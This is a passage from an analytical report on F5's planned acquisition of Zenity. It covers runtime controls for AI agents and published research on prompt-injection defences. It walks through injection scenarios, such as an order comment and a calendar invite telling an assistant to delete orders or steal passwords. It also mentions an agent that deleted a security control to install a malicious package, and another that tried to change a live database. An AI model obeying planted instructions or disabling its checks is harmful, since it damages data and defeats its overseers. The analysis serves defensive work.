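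Amazon has a similar tool, AgentCore Policy, which converts ordinary English into a policy language called Cedar. Brooker (2026) shows a Cedar rule that lets signed-in users call a refund tool through a particular gateway. The rule specifies who is acting, what they may do and where. The retailer's rule could likewise specify the reporting agent, the forbidden changes and the orders database. Software can check each part with a simple comparison, so no AI model has to interpret the administrator's sentence again.

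Google Cloud's semantic governance feature instead keeps the rules in natural language and checks every proposed tool call against them and the user's intent. This should work better in situations the administrator didn't foresee, but the rules have to be interpreted each time, and the result may not always be the same.

Zenity settles the interpretation of a rule once, while a person can still correct it, but that person has to notice any mistakes. Databases have several commands that destroy data, so a rule that blocks "delete" might miss "truncate", which empties a whole table. An administrator who can't read the policy language might approve the rule without noticing the gap.

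A trial run helps to catch the opposite error, a rule that blocks legitimate work. Wise's article on Zenity's website, *Why Every AI Agent Needs a Runtime Boundary*, recommends running each new rule in a detection-only mode first. The software then logs every action the rule would have blocked but lets it through. The retailer might discover that its agent saves finished reports in the same database, and narrow the rule to the table of orders. A trial can't reveal the missing "truncate" unless the agent uses that command during it.

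### Blocking the deletion

Now suppose a dishonest customer types an instruction into the comments box of an order, telling any AI assistant that reads it to delete the customer's orders. When the sales manager asks for a list of November's returns, the agent reads the comment along with the order, and its model proposes a delete command.

If the manager built the agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the platform pauses before the agent uses the database tool and sends Zenity a request for a decision. Microsoft says the request includes the proposed tool call, the agent's stated reason for making it, the user's prompt, recent chat history, the results of earlier tool calls, and the identities of the agent and user. The rule forbids this agent to delete orders, so Zenity returns "block". The agent stops without deleting the orders, and the manager sees a notice that the message was blocked.

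A rule can recognise a deletion more easily when the agent has a separate tool called "delete order", because the rule only has to match the tool's name. If the agent instead has one tool that runs any database command, the software must read the command to tell whether it deletes anything.

Zenity can also record a violation without blocking it, or quarantine the whole agent. Deutscher says the response depends on how severe the violation is. Wise recommends using the kill switch, which cuts off an agent's access to all tools and data, only during active incidents. Blocking a single deletion is enough for the retailer, because the manager can still use the agent to look up coat sales.

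Some rules cover a sequence of steps. In the calendar example from earlier, the assistant is allowed to open a file of passwords and to send files to clients. A rule could stop it from sending anything outside the company after it opens a sensitive file. About a third of Zenity's ready-made rules work on sequences like this. They are fairly crude, since this one would also stop an employee from sending a confidential contract to the client who is due to sign it.

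Zenity describes three rules that customers have written. A global financial firm blocks any message that names a certain confidential project from reaching an agent. The same firm stops an agent from acting if the agent's registered human owner no longer has an active account. An asset manager blocks its agents from contacting certain outside domains. Software can enforce all three by matching a name or looking up an account, without working out what an agent intends.

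### What the log keeps

Zenity divides an agent's activity into steps, such as a user's message, a data retrieval, a tool call or a request to another agent. According to Zenity's *AI Detection & Response*, the record of each step includes the time, user, agent and application. An investigator at the retailer could follow these records from the manager's question to the retrieval of the order and then to the attempted deletion. Following them should lead the investigator to the comment that caused the attempt.

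The log doesn't contain the comment, however. Zenity keeps the details of each step for three months, but it processes message text and tool inputs in memory without storing them. An investigator who needs the text has to fetch it from the original platform through Zenity. Not storing the text limits how much confidential material a thief could steal from Zenity. But if the platform has deleted the text, the investigator may never find out what the agent read.

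Three months may also be too short. Zenity's researchers planted false entries in ChatGPT's memory that kept an attack going in later sessions. If a company discovered such an attack after four months, its first steps would have disappeared from Zenity's log. Customers can avoid this by regularly copying the records into their own systems.

### What Zenity means by "intent"

In its August announcement, Zenity said that its platform decides "deterministically" whether to allow an action by understanding what the agent intends. A deterministic check, such as a list of permitted domains, always gives the same answer to the same input. An AI model judging intent generally doesn't, and Zenity's technical guide describes the results of its model-based checks as "probabilistic".

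Zenity's software can't observe intentions directly, so it can only compare what an agent is doing with evidence of what it should be doing. Zenity's and Microsoft's manuals mention several kinds of evidence the software could use.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | When it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | A deletion has nothing to do with a list of returns | The request is vague, such as "deal with my inbox" |
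| The agent's written instructions | A reporting agent has no reason to change data | The builder wrote them too broadly |
| Earlier steps | The agent has just read text from a stranger | Many legitimate tasks also involve strangers' text |
| The agent's usual behaviour | It is using a new tool or sending data somewhere new | The agent is new, or its job has changed |
| The agent's stated reason | The reason doesn't match the proposed action | The attacker has already fooled the model that wrote it |

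Zenity calls it "intent breaking" when an agent's behaviour departs from the user's request. To detect this, a language model compares the request with the agent's actions. This check could catch the calendar theft without a specific rule about passwords. It has less information when an agent starts automatically, for example whenever an email arrives, because there is no user request to compare the actions with.

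According to the technical guide, these language-model checks run asynchronously, so the agent carries on without waiting for the result. This avoids delays for the user, but it also means a check can't prevent the action it evaluates. At the retailer, a check might report the deletion a few minutes after the orders were gone. Zenity's *An Agent Doesn't Need to Be Hacked to Delete Your Database* argues that software has to stop irreversible actions before they happen.

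Other Zenity pages describe analysing an agent's intent early enough to block its actions. *Secure the Coding and Personal Agents Already Running on Your Endpoints* says Zenity analyses prompts, tool calls, commands and memory to determine what a coding agent is trying to accomplish, and can block a dangerous call before it runs. The technical guide may be out of date, or Zenity may use quick model checks before an action and slower ones afterwards. The second explanation is plausible because Zenity says it can block off-topic requests and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and these are hard to recognise with fixed rules alone.

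Zenity's *Closing the Guardrail Gap*, about agents built with OpenAI's AgentKit, contrasts the company's "rule-based, deterministic enforcement" with guardrails that depend on a model. This fits the claim about intent if a model first labels a message as suspicious and a fixed rule then blocks every later tool call. The rule would be deterministic, but it would do nothing whenever the model failed to apply the label. It is therefore misleading to say that Zenity recognises intent "deterministically", though the word fairly describes how it applies its rules.

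Fixed rules apply however persuasive an attacker is. The ban on deleting orders holds whatever the dishonest customer writes in the comment, as long as the rule covers the command. Zenity's *See the Threat, Stop the Action* acknowledges that fixed rules often raise false alarms when language is ambiguous, and the company says its model-based checks reduce them. Zenity's customers would sensibly use fixed rules for actions that are never acceptable, such as this agent deleting orders, and model judgements for actions that are only sometimes acceptable, such as sending a file to a client.

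### What Zenity can see and stop on each platform

Zenity's *Inline Prevention* lists blocking as available for Copilot Studio, Cursor and Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. The table combines this list with information from Zenity's other manuals.

| Where the agent runs | How Zenity connects | What Zenity can stop in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise | Reads records of activity that the platform supplies | Nothing, as far as the manuals show |
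| Copilot Studio | Receives each proposed tool call from Microsoft | Tool calls, but not ordinary conversation |
| Azure AI Foundry | Checks prompts and responses through a direct integration | Prompts and responses |
| Coding agents on staff computers | Runs a program that the coding agent calls at set points | Prompts and tool calls, where the agent's maker permits it |
| A company's custom-built agents | Receives whatever steps the developer's code submits | Submitted steps, if the code obeys the answer |

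For Microsoft 365 Copilot, an administrator lets Zenity read conversation transcripts and audit logs. The data arrives within minutes, soon enough for an investigation but probably too late to stop a theft like the one in the calendar example.

Zenity promises more on its sales page for Boundaries, where it says that a rule, once written, is "already enforced" on Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Salesforce's Agentforce and several other platforms. The manuals may be out of date. *Inline Prevention*, for example, lists the coding agent Claude Code as "coming soon", while another manual already explains how to connect it. Even so, a customer would need to ask, for each platform, whether Zenity can block an action or only report it.

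Microsoft says that a Copilot Studio agent goes ahead if Zenity doesn't answer within one second. By default, then, agents would keep running without Zenity's protection during an outage at Zenity. Administrators can change a setting so that the platform blocks the request when Zenity is slow or returns an error.

Copilot Studio also skips the check for "classic" agents, which don't use a model to choose their tools. And because Zenity checks only tool calls in Copilot Studio, it may miss a leak in conversation. For example, the exposed Copilot Studio agents that Zenity's researchers found might reveal their internal tools in a reply without calling any of them.

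On staff computers, Zenity relies largely on hooks, which are points where a coding agent pauses to run another program. Cursor, for example, has hooks before it runs a command and after it edits a file. Elastic, which sells search and security software, explains that the other program can stop the action at some hooks but only observe it at others.

Zenity installs a background program on Windows and Mac computers and connects it to Claude Code and Cursor. Hooks in these tools run the program when the user submits a prompt, and before and after each tool call. Some developers on Windows run Claude Code inside a Linux environment, where Zenity says an administrator has to add the hooks by hand. The company also strongly recommends setting a password that prevents users from removing the program. Agents may need the same restriction, because Zenity describes one that deleted a security control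 that had stopped it from installing a malicious package.

Zenity also runs risky skills and files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can observe what they do. This might help against malicious skills like those on skills.sh, but the attackers left the copies harmless at first, so Zenity would have had to test them again after the attackers changed them.

Some AI companies now offer hooks that run on their own servers. Anthropic can send each prompt to a server that the customer chooses, and Claude continues only after that server returns "allow". Since nothing runs on the employee's computer, an employee or agent can't disable the check by removing a program. A single setup covers Claude, Claude Code and the desktop agent Cowork, including their tool calls.

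In principle, Zenity gets the widest access to custom-built agents. The developer's code can send every prompt, tool call and retrieval to Zenity and wait for it to return "allow" or "deny", with reasons for any denial. But the developer has to include that check at every step. If they later add a tool without the check, the agent can use that tool without Zenity seeing it.

These differences explain F5's remark that Zenity alone can enforce its rules only "to the extent of its integrations". A platform's maker decides which steps to show Zenity, how long to wait for an answer and whether to follow it. Zenity's one partial way around this is its own gateway, which can block requests sent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Zenity still depends on the platform to block requests that don't pass through the gateway.

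Otto notes that agents also rarely stay on one platform. The retailer's agent in Copilot Studio might send a request to a second agent on another platform to update the orders. If that platform only supplies logs, Zenity may be able to block the first agent's request, but once the request has gone through, Zenity can't stop the second agent from deleting the orders.

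## What does F5 add by inspecting the agent's traffic?

F5 can stop a request after it has left the agent, even when the maker of the agent's platform gives Zenity no way to block it. This works only if the request passes through F5's equipment or software on its way to an application. F5 would rely on Zenity for context about the agent. The companies plan to connect their products but haven't yet.

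### The AI security products F5 already sells

F5 built its AI Security Platform largely from companies it had bought. In September 2025, it announced the purchase of CalypsoAI, which makes guardrails and testing tools for AI models. SecurityWeek puts the price at $180 million. F5 launched the platform in June 2026, the same day it announced that it had bought SurePath AI. It also bought Fletch in 2025, whose AI agents help security teams sort through alerts. These are probably the three earlier AI purchases that Futurum counts.

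CalypsoAI's technology is used both before and after an AI system goes live. A bank with a new customer chatbot, for example, could first test it against a library that F5 (2026) says contains more than 140,000 attack patterns. If one of them makes the chatbot reveal account details, the bank can turn that result into a guardrail. Once the chatbot is live, the software applies the guardrails to customers' questions and the chatbot's answers.

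SurePath AI looks for AI tools that employees use without permission. Zenity requires an administrator to connect each AI platform first, but SurePath AI works from network traffic, so it might find an agent that is missing from Zenity's inventory. It analyses traffic "out of band", meaning it doesn't hold up requests while it examines them. This kind of analysis can reveal a risky agent but can't by itself stop the agent's next action.

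F5 already inspects some agents' traffic inline. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, runs a gateway that carries agents' requests to AI models. Since September 2026, customers have been able to set this gateway to send each prompt to F5's guardrails before it reaches the model, and each response before it reaches the agent. Previously, according to F5 (2026), customers had to route the traffic through a separate F5 inspection layer or do without F5's rules. The announcement describes checks between the agent and the model, but none between the agent and its tools.

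In June, Anand said the platform gave security chiefs "continuous control over every model, agent, and API". F5 also said that SurePath AI could classify the intent behind each use of AI. In the December post that Otto quotes, Anand wrote, "F5 alone can enforce, but without agent context." The December statement fits better with what traffic can show. Software that inspects an employee's traffic may be able to tell that the employee is using AI to write code, but it can't read the instructions that a colleague gave an agent on another company's platform.

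### What F5 can see and stop

Suppose the retailer in the example has put F5's software in front of the API that both agents use to reach the orders database. The delete request then has to pass through that software, whether it comes from the Copilot Studio agent or from the second agent, which Zenity may be unable to stop. F5's software can decrypt the request, identify which orders it would delete and reject it.

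F5's software would have trouble determining whether the deletion was wrong. A customer may have asked the retailer to erase their data, and a legitimate deletion request would look the same. The agent may also be using the sales manager's account, so the software might not detect that an agent sent the request.

Some actions never pass through F5's equipment. A coding agent that deletes files on a developer's laptop may send nothing over the network. An employee working from home may connect directly to a cloud service, bypassing the company's equipment. When an agent in Copilot Studio copies text from an Outlook email into a Teams message, the whole operation can happen inside Microsoft's cloud, where the retailer can't install an F5 device.

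For actions inside Copilot Studio, an outside company depends on Microsoft's "security webhook", a request for a decision that the platform sends before an agent uses a tool. Zenity receives these requests, but so does Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, according to its *Prisma AIRS Integrates with Microsoft Copilot Studio for AI Security*. The purchase therefore adds little for an agent that stays inside Microsoft's services.

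The table assumes that the retailer has F5's software in front of the orders API but nowhere else.

| Action | Zenity alone | F5 alone | Both, if the plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Copilot Studio agent deletes orders through the API | Can block it | Can block it, without knowing its purpose | Two chances to block it |
| An agent in ChatGPT Enterprise deletes orders through the API | Can report it | Can block it, without knowing its purpose | Can block it, knowing what the agent is for |
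| Microsoft 365 Copilot opens a confidential file in Microsoft's cloud | Can report it | Doesn't see it | Can report it |
| A coding agent deletes files on a laptop | Can block it, where the agent's maker permits | Doesn't see it | Same as Zenity alone |

The purchase makes the most difference in the second row. François Locoh-Donou, F5's chief executive, claimed more broadly that "context alone can only raise an alert", as KBY Technologies quotes him from GovInfoSecurity. That understates what Zenity does, since it can already block tool calls in Copilot Studio. His other remark, that "control without context risks blocking legitimate work", accurately describes F5's own difficulty.

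### The calendar invitation in the joint system

F5 plans to enforce Zenity's boundaries in front of the apps, APIs and models that agents call. Otto reports that in the calendar example, the system could block the hidden instruction while still letting the assistant read the invitation and do its job. Otto doesn't say where the block would happen, but there are three plausible places.

Suppose the company built the assistant itself and routes all the assistant's traffic through F5. Before the attack, Zenity recorded that the assistant prepares briefings and may read calendars and files. It also recorded that the assistant has no reason to send files outside the company, and passed this to F5's controls as a boundary.

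F5 can first intervene when the assistant sends the invitation's text to the AI model. Its guardrails might flag the outsider's sentence as prompt injection. Rejecting the whole prompt would leave the employee without a briefing, so the software would have to remove the sentence and let the rest through. If the guardrails miss the sentence, the assistant searches the file store for passwords. This search is unusual for a briefing, but blocking it would be a mistake if tomorrow's meeting were about the company's password policy.

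The assistant then tries to send the files to an outside address. This step is the easiest to judge because the boundary forbids it, whatever the invitation says. F5's software rejects the request and returns an error. The assistant can still write the briefing from the calendar and the files it has opened. The passwords may have reached the model by then, but they haven't left the company.

For this to work, F5's software has to detect that the assistant sent the request. Because the assistant uses the employee's account, the software might not be able to distinguish the assistant's requests from the employee's. It would then have to either block the employee's legitimate emails or let the theft through. One solution is to give each agent its own identity and attach proof of it to every request. Companies could do this for agents they build themselves, but for other agents they would need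 the platform maker's help, and F5 hopes to reduce that dependence.

Some of Zenity's checks use a language model and are too slow to finish before the agent moves on. F5 would probably have to store the boundary in its own software in advance, because checking every request with Zenity would add a delay and make the agent's work depend on Zenity's service being available.

Blocking one request may also not be enough, as the Amazon order placed through Atlas showed. If its email is blocked, the calendar assistant might try to put the passwords in a document that outsiders can open. The boundary would have to cover every such route, including any that don't pass through F5.

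### Training Zenity's models on F5's traffic

The companies also plan to exchange data. Zenity would use records of the traffic F5 inspects to help train its models for recognising unusual behaviour, and F5's controls would use Zenity's information about each agent to determine what is normal for that agent. Deutscher reports that F5 will particularly emphasise Zenity's models when it integrates the two companies' software.

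Suppose a platform's log shows only that the retailer's reporting agent used its orders tool 30 times on Monday. F5's records might also show that each request fetched about 200 orders and that all 30 requests came during office hours. If the agent asked for 400,000 orders at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, a model trained on those records could flag the request, and F5's software could hold it.

But traffic records don't show whether an agent should have done what it did. If the reporting agent had been reading customers' home addresses unnecessarily for a year, a model trained on its traffic would classify that as normal. An attacker could also exploit this by starting with small thefts and increasing them slowly. Zenity's records of the agent's instructions and permissions should help, because the software can compare a request with those rather than only with past behaviour.

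Some of F5's customers may be unable to share their traffic records with Zenity's models. F5 advertises its platform for "air-gapped" networks, which have no internet connection, but Zenity's product is a cloud service. Records from an air-gapped network couldn't reach the models unless F5 made a version of them that ran on the customer's own machines. Other customers may refuse because the records could contain confidential data. Press reports don't say what F5 would remove from the records, or whether it would train one model for everyone or a separate one for each customer.

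### What exists and what F5 has only announced

| Feature | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| F5's guardrails for prompts and responses | Available |
| Discovery of employees' AI tools from network traffic | Part of F5's platform since June |
| Zenity's blocking in Copilot Studio | Available |
| Zenity's boundaries enforced in F5's traffic path | Planned |
| F5's traffic records used to train Zenity's models | Planned |
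| One set of controls for users, models and agents | Planned |

The last row comes from the subtitle of F5's press release, as carried by Targeted News Service. According to Faisal and the German report *700-Millionen-Deal bei KI-Sicherheit* (2026), F5 and Zenity will fully integrate into a single AI security platform.

GovInfoSecurity reported on 4 December that F5 would also keep offering Zenity as a standalone cloud service. KBY Technologies, which relays the report, couldn't find that promise in F5's press release. F5 could sell Zenity both separately and as part of the platform. Whether Zenity stays available separately matters most to customers who use another company's network equipment, since they would gain little from the joint system. KBY Technologies sensibly advises them to get a commitment in writing.

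Press reports give no schedule for the integration. After F5 announced its last big AI purchase, CalypsoAI, it took about nine months to launch the AI Security Platform. If F5 closes the Zenity purchase between January and March 2027 and works at roughly the same pace, a joint product would arrive between October and December 2027. It could take longer because Zenity connects to many platforms that F5 doesn't control.

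A launch wouldn't necessarily mean that the products worked as one. *F5 CEO On Massive AI Security Opportunity* (Alspach, 2026) describes the June platform as combining SurePath AI's technology with guardrails and attack testing from an earlier purchase. KBY Technologies argues that F5's four purchases "do not yet make one product" and expects customers to face separate consoles and licences until F5 can apply a single policy to models, users and agents. A useful test will be whether an administrator can write the rule against deleting orders once and have both Zenity's and F5's software enforce it.

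### F5 as a target

An attacker who broke into an F5 device could read agents' requests, steal the access keys that some requests contain, and switch off the checks. In the joint system, the device might also hold Zenity's description of what each agent can reach, which would help the attacker choose a target.

The files the intruder copied from F5 before October 2025 included BIG-IP source code, which makes it easier to look for flaws in the product. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, attributes the theft to a nation-state attacker. F5 released patches and said it had found no evidence that anyone was actively exploiting the stolen information. Lowenstein (2025), a law firm's client alert, still urged clients to install the patches promptly and look for unusual log-ins and changes to device settings. The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued federal agencies an emergency directive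 on F5 devices.

In November 2025, F5 and the security company CrowdStrike made it possible to run CrowdStrike's monitoring software directly on BIG-IP. Companies often can't install such software on network devices, so an intruder there may go unnoticed. CrowdStrike (2025) offered the software for BIG-IP free until 14 October 2026.

In May 2026, F5 also fixed an NGINX flaw rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity and a BIG-IP flaw rated 9.1, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in F5 NGINX, BIG-IP and BIG-IQ* (2026). Two more NGINX flaws followed in June. Attackers could use them to crash parts of the server and, under certain conditions, run their own code on it, according to the agency's *High-Severity Vulnerabilities in NGINX* (2026). SecurityWeek noted at the time that attackers had recently targeted NGINX.

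In July, F5 fixed eight flaws in NGINX and BIG-IP, the worst with a severity of 9.2, according to SecurityWeek's *F5 Patches Multiple NGINX, BIG-IP Vulnerabilities*. F5 issued both the June and July fixes outside its normal schedule. In November, Otto reported that researchers had released five NGINX exploits (programs or instructions for attacking a flaw). One combined a bug in how NGINX handles HTTP/2, a common web protocol, with an operating system flaw to take over the whole machine. If that machine also checked agents' requests, the attacker would control those checks.

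The number of flaws is weak evidence that F5 writes worse software than its competitors. NGINX is so widely used that researchers and attackers have good reason to study it closely. The theft is more troubling, because the intruder kept access to F5's own systems for a long time.

Companies that send their traffic through F5 already face most of this risk. Using the same equipment to supervise agents would give an intruder more to gain, but it wouldn't necessarily add another device to attack. A company new to F5 would take on all of the risk. Using Zenity alone would avoid F5's devices, but Zenity's cloud service also holds a map of its customers' agents and has access to many of their platforms.

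## How well do defences of this kind work?

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Zenity's product, and its joint product with F5 doesn't exist yet. An outside laboratory has tested F5's guardrails, but F5's summaries of the results don't give a false-alarm rate. The best evidence comes from research on similar defences. Several of these stop nearly all the attacks in standard tests, but many also stop agents from doing much of their work.

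### What outsiders have tested

F5 hired the testing firm SecureIQLab to attack its AI Guardrails. According to F5 (2026), the guardrails blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.4%. They blocked 98.7% of attacks in the category closest to Zenity's work, which covers agents' unauthorised use of tools and APIs. F5 says it had no part in designing or running the test.

In a second evaluation, SecureIQLab combined the guardrails with F5's web firewall. The firewall alone stopped 19% of the attacks aimed at AI models, and adding the guardrails raised this to 97%. The combination stopped 95% of prompt injections, compared with 99.3% for the guardrails in the larger test. The score therefore depends partly on which attacks a laboratory chooses.

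A filter that blocked every message would stop every attack but be useless, because it would also block every legitimate message. F5 reports "93.4% false positive avoidance" for the web firewall but gives no such figure for the guardrails. Yet F5's *Evaluating enterprise AI security* advises buyers to expect sellers to disclose "false-positive tradeoffs".

Zenity points out that the research firm Gartner named it the "Company to Beat" in AI agent governance in April 2026. Zenity says Gartner considered its technology, customers, partners and business model. Gartner was judging Zenity's position in the market, which doesn't show how many attacks the product stops.

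### How researchers score a defence

Researchers usually give an agent a set of tasks in a simulated office and hide malicious instructions in some of the material it reads. They then count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted and how often it still finishes the user's task.

The most widely used test of this kind is AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. An agent can plan most of the tasks at the outset. To pay a bill, for example, it opens the file and sends the money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan along the way. They built a harder test with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first.

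The table shows some of their results for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Defence | Approach | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.8% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| ProtectAI | Looks for malicious text | 0.9% | 0% | 0.6% |
| PIGuard | Looks for malicious text | 1.7% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| PromptGuard2 | Looks for malicious text | 27.2% | 60.0% | 20.8% |
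| Progent | Limits which tools the agent may use | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| DRIFT | Plans ahead, then checks departures from the plan | 0.8% | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before reading anything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist these attacks better. Li and colleagues chose older models deliberately, because newer ones have probably seen the standard attack wording in training. The attack rates are therefore a poor guide to how today's agents would fare. The lost tasks are more informative, since they mostly result from how the defences work. Li also helped to develop PIGuard and DRIFT, so the low scores for those two didn't come from a competitor.

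### Looking for malicious text

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case "injection" and "harmless". In the calendar example, it would check the invitation before the assistant read it and ideally detect the outsider's sentence about passwords. This should often work, because there is rarely a good reason for an invitation to include instructions to collect password files. Classifiers can also be small and fast, and they don't require any information about the agent.

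These defences struggle because harmless text is also full of instructions. In AgentDyn, ProtectAI and PIGuard flagged so much harmless text that the agent finished almost nothing, even without an attack. PromptGuard2 flagged less text but missed many attacks. It also discards everything a tool has returned if it finds an injection there, so the assistant would lose the time and place of the meeting along with the attacker's sentence. F5 aims to block only the attacker's sentence, which is harder.

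Defences can sharply reduce the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes, even with a newer model and easier tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran the AgentDojo tasks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which resisted more than 90% of the standard attacks without a defence. PIGuard stopped the rest, but the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Defences generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them, and in the same study adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard 8.2% of the time.

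Classifiers can also fail on input unlike the text they were trained on. *Parallax* (2026) describes a test of a defence system on 50 ordinary developer actions, such as saving files and sending email. On its strictest setting, the system blocked 18 of them. A text classifier caused 14 of those errors by labelling harmless actions as injections with full confidence. On the default setting, which sends such actions to a second check, the system blocked none.

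### Judging what the agent does

A monitor checks whether the agent's actions fit the task. The theft requires the assistant to send files to a stranger, however innocently the outsider words the invitation. A monitor can also catch an agent that goes wrong without an attacker.

In *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the agent predicts at each step which tools it will probably need next. If it then chooses a tool it didn't predict, the software searches the documents the agent has read for the passage that caused the change. If another model judges that passage malicious, the software hides only that passage and the agent chooses again. The software also checks details such as email addresses, because an attacker can redirect an email without changing the tool.

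This is close to what F5 promises for the calendar invitation, and the results are encouraging. Wang and colleagues report that on AgentDyn, attacks succeeded about as rarely as with the best existing defences, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without an attack. GPT-4o-mini scored 66% on the study's measure of planning when it predicted one step at a time, but only 10% when it had to plan the whole task in advance.

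Anthropic has tested a monitor on real work. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a model-based check decides whether an action can go ahead without the user's approval. Anthropic built it partly because its agents had been overeager; one had tried to change a live database. A quick check examines each action, and a slower one reviews whatever the first flags. gu-log (2026) relays the company's results.

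| Test material | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data thefts | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms but also let more harmful actions through. Anthropic apparently thought the result was worthwhile, because it later made auto mode the default for several subscription plans.

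An outside test was much less favourable. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests for jobs such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service, and varied how specific the requests were. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and stopped 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Some of the 115 never reached the model-based check, but the check still missed 70% of the actions that did reach it and should have been stopped.

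These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because the two tests used different material. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from a small sample, about nine misses in 52 incidents, and the outside test focused on requests where it was unclear how much the user had authorised. Vague requests are a problem for Zenity's intent checks too.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

A developer can build the agent so that a successful injection achieves little, instead of trying to recognise an attack. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers including several at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the agent's work between two models.

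With CaMeL, the calendar assistant would work like this:

1. The planning model sees the employee's request but not the calendar. It writes a short program to fetch tomorrow's meetings, find the related files, summarise them and save a briefing.
2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When the program needs someone to read an invitation, it passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
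4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data came from and whether a policy allows it to go to that destination.

The outsider's sentence can cause the second model to put nonsense in the briefing, but it can't get the passwords sent anywhere, because the program has no step for sending files and the second model can't add one. The policies in step 4 guard against attacks that change the data without changing the plan. For example, if the program pays a bill, an attacker could change the account number in the bill, so a policy might allow payments only to known suppliers.

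*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in groups of agents that give one another work. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The paper also shows that protecting each agent separately isn't enough, because one agent can copy untrusted text into its request to another, which then treats the text as an instruction. Sending instructions and data separately between agents reduced successful attacks to zero. The agents completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

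The same problem could affect the retailer's two agents, and a control in front of the orders database would help whichever one was fooled.

CaMeL's weakness is that the program has to be written before the agent reads anything. If an invitation says that the agenda has moved to another site, the assistant can't decide to look there unless the program already allows for it. Every AgentDyn task needs that kind of flexibility, and CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. If the planning model misunderstands the employee and writes a harmful program, CaMeL stops it only if a policy forbids one of the steps. The developer also has to build CaMeL into the agent, so neither F5 nor Zenity could add it to Microsoft 365 Copilot from outside.

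Fixed limits on tools and data are easier to add from outside, and they are the closest match to Zenity's boundaries. Progent tries to give the agent only the access it needs at each stage, but on AgentDyn's longer tasks it gradually blocked almost every useful tool. *ActGov* (2026) reports a better outcome with policies prepared in advance. A model extracts the facts about each proposed action, and ordinary software compares them with the policies. Attacks on AgentDyn succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, and the defence disrupted the agent's work less than CaMeL did. However, the researchers derived the policies from other tasks in the same benchmark, and a real company's agents may do jobs that nobody anticipated.

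Exact rules can be very reliable within their scope. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a monitor enforced rules such as requiring the user's consent before certain actions. No violation got through, and the monitor raised no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations in each of four case studies. The monitor's design guarantees the first result if the software reads the facts of each action correctly, but the guarantee doesn't cover harm outside the rules.

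### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of which are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, and the false alarm rate is a quarter of that of Anthropic's detector.

On an average day, the detector catches 9.9 of the 10 malicious actions. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless actions, or about 1,000. Only about 1% of the roughly 1,010 alarms are real. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 84 hours a day, the work of ten or eleven people.

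Even if a detector caught all 10 attacks, about 1% of its alarms would be real, because harmless actions trigger nearly all the alarms. Only a lower false-alarm rate would raise that share much.

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% |

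The false-alarm rate has to fall a hundredfold, to one harmless action in 100,000, for half the alarms to be real, and about 900-fold for nine in ten to be real.

Security teams already face this problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Staff often respond to false alarms by adding exceptions to the rule that triggered them. Unlike dismissing one alert, this changes the rule permanently, and an attacker whose actions match the exception will go unnoticed.

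Research on AI agents shows the same pattern. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector whose overall accuracy score seemed respectable. When 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real. The illustrative company's rate is 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

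Most published tests are too small to show whether a detector is good enough. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) is relevant to F5's plan because it compares monitors with and without a profile of the agent's purpose. But its main test contained 10,439 attacked runs and only 97 harmless ones, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 1%. The exact rules described above raised no false alarms, but they were tested on only 200 conversations. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1.5% of conversations would have about a one in twenty chance of passing that test. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

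### How much knowing the task could help

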